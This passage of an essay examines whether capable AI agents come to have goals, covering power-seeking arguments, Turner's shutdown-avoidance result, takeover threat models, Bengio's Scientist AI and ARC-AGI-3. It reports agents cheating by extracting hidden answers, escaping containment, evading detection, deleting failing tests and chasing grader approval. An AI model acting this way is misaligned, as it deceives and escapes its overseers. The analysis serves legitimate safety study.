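An agent's horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. With b = 1 in the formula, an agent whose horizon is 40 hours at 50% success has a horizon of 10 hours at 80% and about 24 minutes at 99%. METR publishes the 80% figure but not the 99% one, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short. A 50% success rate can reflect consistent success on some tasks and consistent failure on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it could do, and gave it only those, would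 see it succeed much more than half the time.

Marcus's point about range has stronger support. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The November 2026 update added some that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong, at the research organisation Epoch AI, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

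Benchmarks may greatly overstate the length of tasks that models can complete in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data on how models perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of capability instead of using METR measurements. But even if the ratios were several times too high, the difference would still be large.

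Running the tea shop is more like this kind of work than like software that a computer can test, because nobody can check on 10 June whether the month will be profitable. A week-long horizon on software therefore shows that agents can already work around unforeseen obstacles for long stretches in at least one field, but not that an agent could run the shop for a week. Unreliability is not entirely reassuring, because an agent can do harm even on a task it fails.

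### From goals to danger

An agent that pursues a goal for a month isn't yet a threat to humanity. The usual argument that it could become one relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that means such as resources and continued operation are useful for many different goals. The tea agent, for example, can't make a profit if someone switches it off on 10 June, and it can do more with $20,000 than with $2,000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in 2012 that, because such means are so widely useful, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

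Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI builds on this idea. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes it. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He argues that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and this will grow until humanity has lost control completely, which would be a catastrophe. The commercial value of agents supports the claim about incentives, but the claims that alignment is hard and that misaligned agents will seek power depend on instrumental convergence.

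Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that an agent may not pursue power even when power would be useful to it. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people who seek some power also stop far short of catastrophe. Thorstad hopes to receive his monthly pay but has no wish to rule the world. So the argument works only if the agent has a goal so large that more power keeps helping. A goal limited to one tea shop's June profits would be too small. The agent must also care so little about everything else that it will accept extreme means.

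Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they defined the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s onwards. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has a lot of power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

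Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer, and that moving towards the states with more options tends to be best. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down for good or settle in one of three other states, and each of the four is equally likely to be the one it values most. Shutting down is then best in one case out of four, or one in a hundred if there are 99 other states.

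Thorstad doesn't dispute the proof but thinks it establishes very little about catastrophe. Avoiding shutdown falls far short of seizing the world's resources, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would take that further step. He also shows that designers could use the theorem to their advantage by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Most agents ought to go there, since it has the most options. If someone objects that a clever agent would see that all of Dreamland is worth about the same, they concede that counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

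His deepest objection is that nobody draws an agent's values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decently brought-up person likely to harm her. An agent that has learned its values from good but imperfect training may be no more likely to harm her than that person is.

Defenders of the argument can give up the theorem and rely on how training has gone wrong in practice. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that this was a very simple system, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a model's answer to such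 a question is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the hidden answer even though it could presumably have explained why doing so was cheating.

Thorstad may also be asking Carlsmith to prove too much. He wants proof that a wide range of agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems would. If companies run millions of agents, a small share with very large goals and few scruples could be enough to cause a catastrophe, if those agents were powerful and nobody could stop them in time. Thorstad is right that nobody can estimate that share from the nature of goals alone. It depends on what developers train agents to care about and whether the goals developers give them end with the task.

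## The case that capable AI can stay tied to the tasks people give it

One reader disagreed with *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in 2023, predicting that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing a book full of foreshadowing, without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness". The reader gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that would win at least half of their blind comparisons with a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, the reader gave an 85% chance that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, which makes about 60% for both. The reader expected the agency to come from a scaffold that prompted the model to plan, criticise the plan, carry it out, review the result and start again.

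Another reader complained that the whole dispute was about what "tool-like" meant, and that nobody knew how to measure it. A third defined a tool as something with no unconditional preferences about the outside world. A calculator has none. If someone put it inside a machine that tries to make money, the machine would have such preferences, but the calculator still wouldn't.

This view doesn't imply that AI is safe. One advocate still put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5 to 15%, partly because people can turn a tool into a bad agent by prompting it.

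### Changing the prompt

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the same essay, proposed a way to tell the two cases apart. Suppose a system is good at working out which action would produce the most X, and someone asks it about Y instead. If it works just as well for Y, its user can choose what it wants by typing. In Christiano's view, the usual argument for AI risk depends on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. That argument doesn't apply to an agent that gets around obstacles to whatever goal it is given, even if "wanting" is a fair word for what it does.

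Daniel Kokotajlo, who mostly agreed with Soares, replied that it was clearer to say such an agent does want things and to ask separately whether people can see and control what it wants. He accepted that people largely could at the time, because agents wrote out their reasoning. He was working on what would happen once agents stopped writing it out honestly.

Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can get a complete plan from a passive adviser, because the world is too unpredictable. Even in chess, a program can't list all its moves before the game starts. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the discussion, suggested asking the adviser again at each step. For example, if a company wanted an AI to achieve something over six months, a person could rate how promising each hour of its work looked. Greenblatt thought this AI would be more likely to want the reviewer's approval than the six-month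 result. It might also perform worse than an AI trained on final results, though he considered this uncertain, and waiting for final results makes training expensive.

Greenblatt also said his position would be undermined if most of agents' power came from reinforcement learning. He found current agents reassuring because their agency came instead from human engineering and from imitating people.

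### How the prediction looks now

The reader was right that AI would learn to do long software tasks. The claim that agency would come from the scaffold has proved less accurate.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes the change. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train a model to complete tasks with software tools, and after training the model still behaves as if rewards were coming. Some of the push to finish a task is therefore now in the model's weights. This means Greenblatt's condition is at least partly met, though it is harder to say how much of an agent's power comes from this training.

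Bengio also cites incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. An agent that cheats on an assigned task is still, in a sense, working on that task. Better evidence against the prediction would be a single aim that agents pursued whatever their prompts said. GPT-5.6 Sol's pursuit of passing scores on separate tasks looks a little like this. It also fits Christiano's 2023 expectation that a system rewarded in many different contexts would probably come to want reward, or something that usually goes with it. The prediction would fail outright if agents regularly kept working towards an aim after the task had ended and their instructions had changed.

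### Maximisers and weaker kinds of agent

Even an agent with goals of its own might be fairly harmless. The researcher Katja Grace argued in 2022 that the word "goal-directed" covers very different machines. A coherent maximiser always takes the action it expects to score highest on one fixed measure of how good the world is. Other systems, which Grace called pseudo-agents, push towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every chance to bring it about.

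She described a range of thermostats. A simple one turns the heating on and off, and a smarter one also controls the windows. The most extreme one will take any worthwhile step to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire.

Most goals are dangerous only in an AI that is close to a maximiser, meaning one that would take any chance to raise its score, however slightly. Instrumental convergence then puts it in competition with everyone else for resources. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be cubes could agree on red cubes, but they would come into conflict if there wasn't enough energy for both projects. A pseudo-agent working for Walmart might plan and forecast very well without ever considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains, because that isn't part of how it learned to behave.

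Some theorists expect pseudo-agents to turn themselves into maximisers, since inconsistent preferences put them at a disadvantage. Grace doubted that they would reliably succeed. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem in how it ranks oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

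Grace also thought companies would stop short of building maximisers. Customers who can't state exactly what they want will get hurt by a machine that pursues their stated goal to the limit, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. But she still expected the market to produce AI with more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

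Grace's clearest example of a weak pseudo-agent is a house-tidying robot that runs on a huge number of if-then rules. It wouldn't find new ways to get the house tidy, whereas long tasks require an agent to find new ways to reach its goal. The best current agents are therefore further along her range than this robot, though a long way from the mining empire. Nobody knows how far along that range disaster becomes likely, and Grace was right that finding out requires measurement.

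### Instructions instead of long-term aims

Carlsmith, whose argument about power-seeking Thorstad criticised, is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training will give AI strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would destroy what people value. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange, and that an AI pushing the whole future towards slightly wrong values would ruin it. But he argues that nobody has to build an AI whose long-term aims we would be happy to see optimised extremely hard. An AI that followed instructions and refused to go rogue would be enough, and it could do this reliably even if its motives were rather alien.

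An AI tied to its tasks would ask only whether its present action follows its instructions. Similarly, a person with a strict rule against lying won't tell a lie now, even if refusing means telling five lies later. An AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to avoid being switched off. One that considers only the present action would let people switch it off, even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards.

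One objection is that customers want results that take years. Carlsmith agrees, and he considers this the most serious reason to expect AI to have long-term goals. But few customers will pay for plans about distant galaxies. An AI told to make money for five years would pursue money because it was following that instruction, and another copy of the same AI could be doing something quite different.

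Whether an AI with some ambition would try to take over also depends, Carlsmith argues, on how content it is with its best honest option, how strongly it objects to the methods a takeover would need, and how much it fears a failed attempt. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, in which case the slightest ambition would be enough. An AI with fewer opportunities might decide against trying.

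Carlsmith admits that an agent's rules and goals can conflict. If an agent must make money but may not lie, it has a reason to look for the most profitable statement that doesn't quite count as a lie. If that statement is also forbidden, the agent can look for the next best one, and a more capable agent will find more of them. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power, and would want to end that reliance as soon as possible.

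Memory creates another difficulty, because it could let an assigned task become a lasting aim. A woman who hires an AI to look after her shop for five years will want it to remember what it is doing. It might keep notes on its aims and revise them as it reflects on what has worked. It could change "keep June's profit up" to "keep the shop profitable", a goal no one gave it, and read the new version at the start of every later session. This is a conjecture, but the process requires only memory and repeated reflection, both of which a scaffold can provide.

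### A predictor with no goals

Bengio would rather separate intelligence from goals altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), developers would train it from scratch and use it to speed up research and check the actions of other AI systems. For instance, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm.

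*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account. An ordinary language model may pick up the aims of the people who wrote its training text, so the Scientist AI's training data would separate facts from things people have said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company announcing that its product is safe. The data would record that the company said this, and the system would have to estimate separately whether it is true.

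Bengio and colleagues would also keep the consequences of the system's predictions from affecting its training. If a system were rewarded whenever its predictions of bank runs came true, it could learn to cause a run by announcing that one was coming. Training on a fixed set of data avoids this, because the system gets no reward for making its predictions come true.

They prove a limit on the chance that training will nevertheless produce a dangerous predictor:

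chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The argument for a small R is that one mistake seldom causes a great disaster. The system also uses the predictor as a guardrail, withholding any answer that the predictor expects would cause too much harm. For a harmful plan to pass this check, the predictor would usually have to underestimate the danger consistently across many related questions, which is unlikely to happen by accident. C should be small because nothing in training rewards the predictor for its effects on the world.

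However, nobody has measured either number, and the proof is only as strong as the arguments for those numbers. Bengio and colleagues also admit that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words. They specify what the data-labelling system must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), the first working products should appear in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. So far, the evidence for the design is theoretical.

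Customers will still want AI that acts. A developer could build an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor which action is most likely to increase sales and having software carry out the answer. Bengio and colleagues would keep any such agency in software that people can inspect and let the predictor veto harmful actions, but their proof doesn't cover the safety of agents built this way. They also count the predictor's lack of memory between questions as a safeguard, but an agent that ran a shop for months would need memory and so lose that safeguard.

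### Limits on agency

If companies are going to sell agents anyway, governments could limit how agentic the products are. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring three properties separately from intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a person. Goal persistence is how well it sticks to a goal when its first attempts fail.

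Their method uses probes, simple classifiers that look for a particular pattern in a network's internal activity. Other researchers had already built probes for a chatbot's impression of its user's age, gender, education and social status, and could alter the impression by changing the activity. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same with agency:

new activity = old activity + α × v

Here v is the pattern associated with a trait such as persistence, and α is the size of the adjustment. An α of 1 shifts the probe's reading by one standard deviation. Software would keep adjusting α until the reading reached the chosen level. An agent in critical infrastructure might have high persistence but little independence, while a research assistant could have more independence.

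Regulators could then require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, and set different limits for different industries. Insurers could charge more to cover more agentic systems. The law could forbid developing systems above a certain level of agency.

Boddy and Joseph report no experiments, so we don't yet know whether anything as complicated as persistence corresponds to one pattern that engineers can turn up and down. Persistence is also much of what customers pay for. The tea shop's owner needs an agent that persists with suppliers but yields at once when she decides to close, and she can't tell from a single persistence score whether she has one.

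Preference rigidity is closer to what Soares and his critics disagreed about. A working probe for it would give them the measurement they lacked in 2023. The results would favour the reader who made the prediction if rigidity stayed low as agents learned to do longer tasks, and Soares if it rose with task length.

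## Whether AI systems model the world and the effects of their own actions

An agent can act on its preferences only if it can predict what its actions will do. Constantin listed this ability among the things AI lacked in 2023. Since then theorists have proved that an agent can't handle a wide range of multi-step goals without it. The best language models have also gone from almost total failure to a perfect score on a test that requires them to work out how their moves affect unfamiliar games.

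### Watching and trying

Suppose the owner of the tea shop wants to know whether reminder emails sell tea. She has 200 customers, half of them regulars. In any month a regular has a 50% chance of buying something and anyone else has a 10% chance. The emails don't change these chances, but she doesn't know that. She prefers writing to people she knows, so last month she emailed 80 regulars and 20 of the others.

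| | Regulars who bought | Others who bought | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42 of 100 |
| Not emailed | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18 of 100 |

A system that learned from the totals would predict, correctly, that a customer who got an email had a 42% chance of buying. But if it then emailed all 200 customers, it could expect 60 of them to buy, or 30%, which is what it could expect if it emailed nobody. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

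P(buys | email) = 0.42, but P(buys | do(email)) = 0.30

The "do" marks an action that someone takes regardless of the circumstances, so the action no longer carries any information about who the customer is. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the figures would still be 42% and 18% with two million customers. An agent could get the right answer by comparing regulars only with other regulars, or by emailing a random half of the customers and seeing what happened.

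Language models learn mostly from records that people made. Some of those records describe experiments, so a model can learn the results of people's interventions. But the records don't describe what will happen when the model itself runs a particular command on a particular company's server.

### What competence implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* (titled *General agents need world models* in the conference version) that a sufficiently competent agent must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. The proof applies regardless of how the agent works inside or how it was trained. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. It also assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in and can eventually get from any state to any other.

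A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth is the number of steps. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n,

its chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best possible chance

Theorists call this a regret bound. If a perfect robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

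Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who can see what such an agent would do, given various goals, can work out a model of its environment. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to pull the lever ten times and to choose between two goals, that the gate opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. The robot can't change the odds, so it should aim for the likelier outcome, and its actions show the observer which one it has chosen. It chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and keeps doing so as the observer raises r, until r reaches 7 and "at most seven" becomes likelier. The switch at 7 tells the observer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pulls, the range would be only about one percentage point wide.

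By doing this for every action in every state, the observer recovers the whole model. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at a depth of 51 and about 0.03 at a depth of 501. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one at a depth of 501 must still have P right to within 0.1. Its estimates for very rare events can still be poor, because the error may be large compared with a tiny probability.

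None of this applies to an agent whose goals all concern the next step. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely each action is to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover those probabilities from its choices.

They also tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. As they gave the agent more training data, it achieved deeper goals and the model they recovered from it became more accurate. The method worked even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. This is encouraging for applying the result to real agents, which also fail at some goals.

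The assumption that the agent sees everything is a bigger limitation. The tea shop's totals were misleading because they left out who was a regular, and real environments have many such hidden causes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and shows that competence at a narrower set of goals is enough.

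### New goals and new circumstances

An earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a button turns on a heater and a lamp at the same time. An agent can get any combination of heat and light that the button allows without knowing whether the heater gets its power through the lamp or the lamp through the heater. But if someone removes the lamp, only an agent that knows the wiring can predict whether the heater will still work.

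Constantin treated world models and causal reasoning as capabilities that researchers would have to discover how to build. The theorems suggest that researchers don't need to build them separately, because an agent that can reach varied, distant goals in changing circumstances already has them, whether or not anybody designed them. Anyone who says that language models have no world model should therefore expect them to fail at most multi-step goals, and has to give up the claim wherever they succeed. But success at software tasks implies only a model of software, and not of other settings such as hospitals or kitchens.

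The theorems also don't show that any particular training method will produce this competence. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the real world. In environments too unpredictable to model, an agent may be unable to manage long tasks. The proof shows that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models have become competent in unfamiliar environments.

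### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, a set of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. A short prompt tells an AI player that it is in a game and should win, but nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so players have to find out by trying things. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so players can rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can block each other. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of the ten finished.

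The score depends on how many moves a player needs:

score for a level = (moves by a typical successful person / moves by the AI)²

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person scores 25%. At launch in March 2026, the four leading models the designers tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%.

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at how two newer models failed. They often noticed what a key did but couldn't turn it into a rule. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth move that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the bucket the right way before dipping it. The models also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger and other games they knew. In another game, Opus passed the first level with a false theory of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second, where the theory no longer worked.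 This is roughly what one would expect from the theorem, since a poor model may be enough for an easy goal but not for a series of harder ones.

By September the best model no longer had these problems. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. When it could also write programs, it built a maze solver for one game, added a model of the moving guards, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI, but Astra needed fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels.

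### Two ways of running the test

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It reached that score only with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard scores of the two November models come from ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

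| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list of results doesn't name the set-up behind the 97.7% for Fable 5.2, but it is presumably one adapted to Anthropic's models.

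The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses older material when it grows too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes the same dispute over an earlier model, which scored 7.8% when it lost its reasoning after each action. Memory also seems to matter more than how long the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up with its reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the standard set-up at maximum effort.

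The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that the higher score depended on this surrounding software. The adapted set-up uses OpenAI's general tools for managing a model's memory. Human players remember their earlier moves too, so the higher score is the fairer comparison with people. The lower score shows how well a model can pick out what is worth writing down, which matters on jobs too long for it to remember everything. The dependence on software would be a serious objection if the software contained advice about the games. In the designers' early tests, software that researchers had written for ARC-AGI-3 raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

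Software can also give a model a method to follow. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against past moves and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games from 13% to 95%. So in July, models could already do much of this modelling and planning when given a method. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra could write down rules and plan with them without such guidance.

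Practice may explain some of the improvement. The designers warned that a developer could train a model on huge numbers of similar games, and they believe something like this happened with their two earlier tests. In a puzzle from those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour for each number although nobody had told it the code. The designers deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones, so memorised answers are useless. But a model could still get better at exploring grid games in general, which would be a real skill, though narrower than the ability to cope with anything new.

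The ability is also far from universal. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, at 2.8% on these games, although it scored 89% on the oldest ARC test, which uses static puzzles.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same move in the same situation always has the same result. Nothing in the game changes while the player thinks, and thinking doesn't lower the score, although GPT-6 Astra's run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 a game. A robot carrying a tray of cups, by contrast, has to deal with slippery floors, imprecise motors and a child who runs past before the robot has finished planning.

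The games leave out the social world almost entirely. Some objects in them behave as if they had aims, but none lies, takes offence or changes its behaviour because it has guessed what the player is trying to do. The tea agent's supplier might do all of these. If the agent threatens to buy elsewhere, the effect depends on whether the supplier believes it, and the agent, unlike a player, can't start over and try a politer email.

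### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models will never cope with this messier world. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers them a dead end. He left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, which Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes as a $1.03 billion bet against language models.

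LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that language models do not understand the physical world, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), which relays an account in The Korea Herald. He said that predicting the next word works well in code and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the physical world is much harder to predict. If language models understood that world, he argued, there should be robots that can do a task without training for it and cars that can drive themselves anywhere. Neither exists, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. He wants AI to learn physical laws and causes, and to predict the effects of its actions.

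In a September talk covered by 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun rejected predicting pixels as the wrong problem. His preferred design, JEPA, predicts a simplified description of a scene, so it can track an oncoming car without forecasting every leaf on the trees behind it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise says that a world model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. LeCun and his opponents disagree about whether models that start from language can learn the right properties.

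Results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the broadest version of LeCun's view. Systems built on language models now work out the rules of the benchmark's unfamiliar games by playing them, often in fewer moves than people need. Even Gary Marcus, who has spent nearly a decade campaigning for AI with explicit symbolic world models, accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that Astra builds them, though he called the robustness of this ability an open question. But LeCun can reply that these games, like code, are predictable once a player knows the rules.

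His driving example is harder to dismiss. The few hours of lessons a teenager needs are misleading, because they follow sixteen years of walking, falling over and watching traffic, but those years are the kind of experience he thinks text can't replace.

The best evidence on whether AI systems model the physical world would come from robots. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark on which the previous best was 20%. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gains like these are hard to reconcile with the view that such models are a dead end, though a score of 41% is consistent with LeCun's claim that they understand physical things much less well than code. His alternative approach hasn't overtaken them either. Tech Times says that research from his own circle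 in May supported the aim of the approach but found that its current models were still brittle.

The theorem supports LeCun's view that agents need world models, but not his view that world models require a different design. An agent could acquire a world model by becoming competent, and the theorem doesn't show which kind of training would produce one sooner.

LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026). His argument about the physical world offers only limited reassurance about extinction, because an agent with access to a company's computers works among files, programs and networks, which are much more predictable than a busy street. Current agents are also most competent in those environments.

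Predicting people may be another weak point. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. The model may understand its users poorly. Or it may understand them well enough but aim for a high grade instead, in which case a better world model wouldn't fix the problem.

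## Whether AI systems keep a goal when their situation or concepts change

When an agent's concepts change, which is called an ontology shift, its goal can stop referring to anything. This happened to the doctor who wanted to balance a patient's humours, and it would happen to Constantin's chess engine. Goals that rely on everyday concepts can fail in the same way.

The owner of the tea shop wants to be able to fill every order for Assam. She tells her agent to keep Assam "in stock", and the agent's software labels each tin as in stock or not. Her wish, her words and the software's labels normally pick out the same tins, so it matters which of them the agent is pursuing only when they differ.

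### Goals whose terms disappear

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) used the term "ontological crisis" for the problem an agent faces when it changes its model of the world and its goal is not well defined in the new one. He imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not include atoms at all, and the agent can then no longer tell which states it should prefer.

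One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. AIXI, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximises the numbers that arrive in a reward channel. Such a goal would still apply however much the agent's theory of physics changed, but de Blanc found it unsatisfactory because the agent may try to manipulate whatever produces the reward, as a coding agent does when it deletes a failing test.

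De Blanc preferred to translate the goal. Suppose U gives the value of each state in the old model, and a map φ gives the chance that a state s in the new model corresponds to each old state o. The new values are then

U_new(s) = sum over all o of φ(o | s) × U(o)

To choose φ, his program searched for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that would let either model replace the other with the smallest total mismatch in predictions. It translated a new state into old terms, used the old model to predict what an action would do, translated the prediction back, and compared the result with the new model's own prediction. It also compared the two models' predictions of what the agent would see.

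His test case was an agent whose goal is to be at the right-hand end of a corridor. Its initial model of the corridor has four squares, and it can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the middle square almost evenly between the two old inner squares. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

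De Blanc admitted that the method was ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models.

### A tin that is only partly in stock

The corridor was an easy case because its right-hand end had an obvious counterpart. Suppose instead that the tea agent values each tin at 1 if it is in stock and 0 if it isn't. It then learns to distinguish tins that are in stock (on the shelf and free to sell), reserved (on the shelf but promised to a customer) and sold (gone).

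| New state | Chance that it matches the old "in stock" | Chance that it matches the old "not in stock" | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In stock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reserved | q | 1 − q | q |
| Sold | 0 | 1 | 0 |

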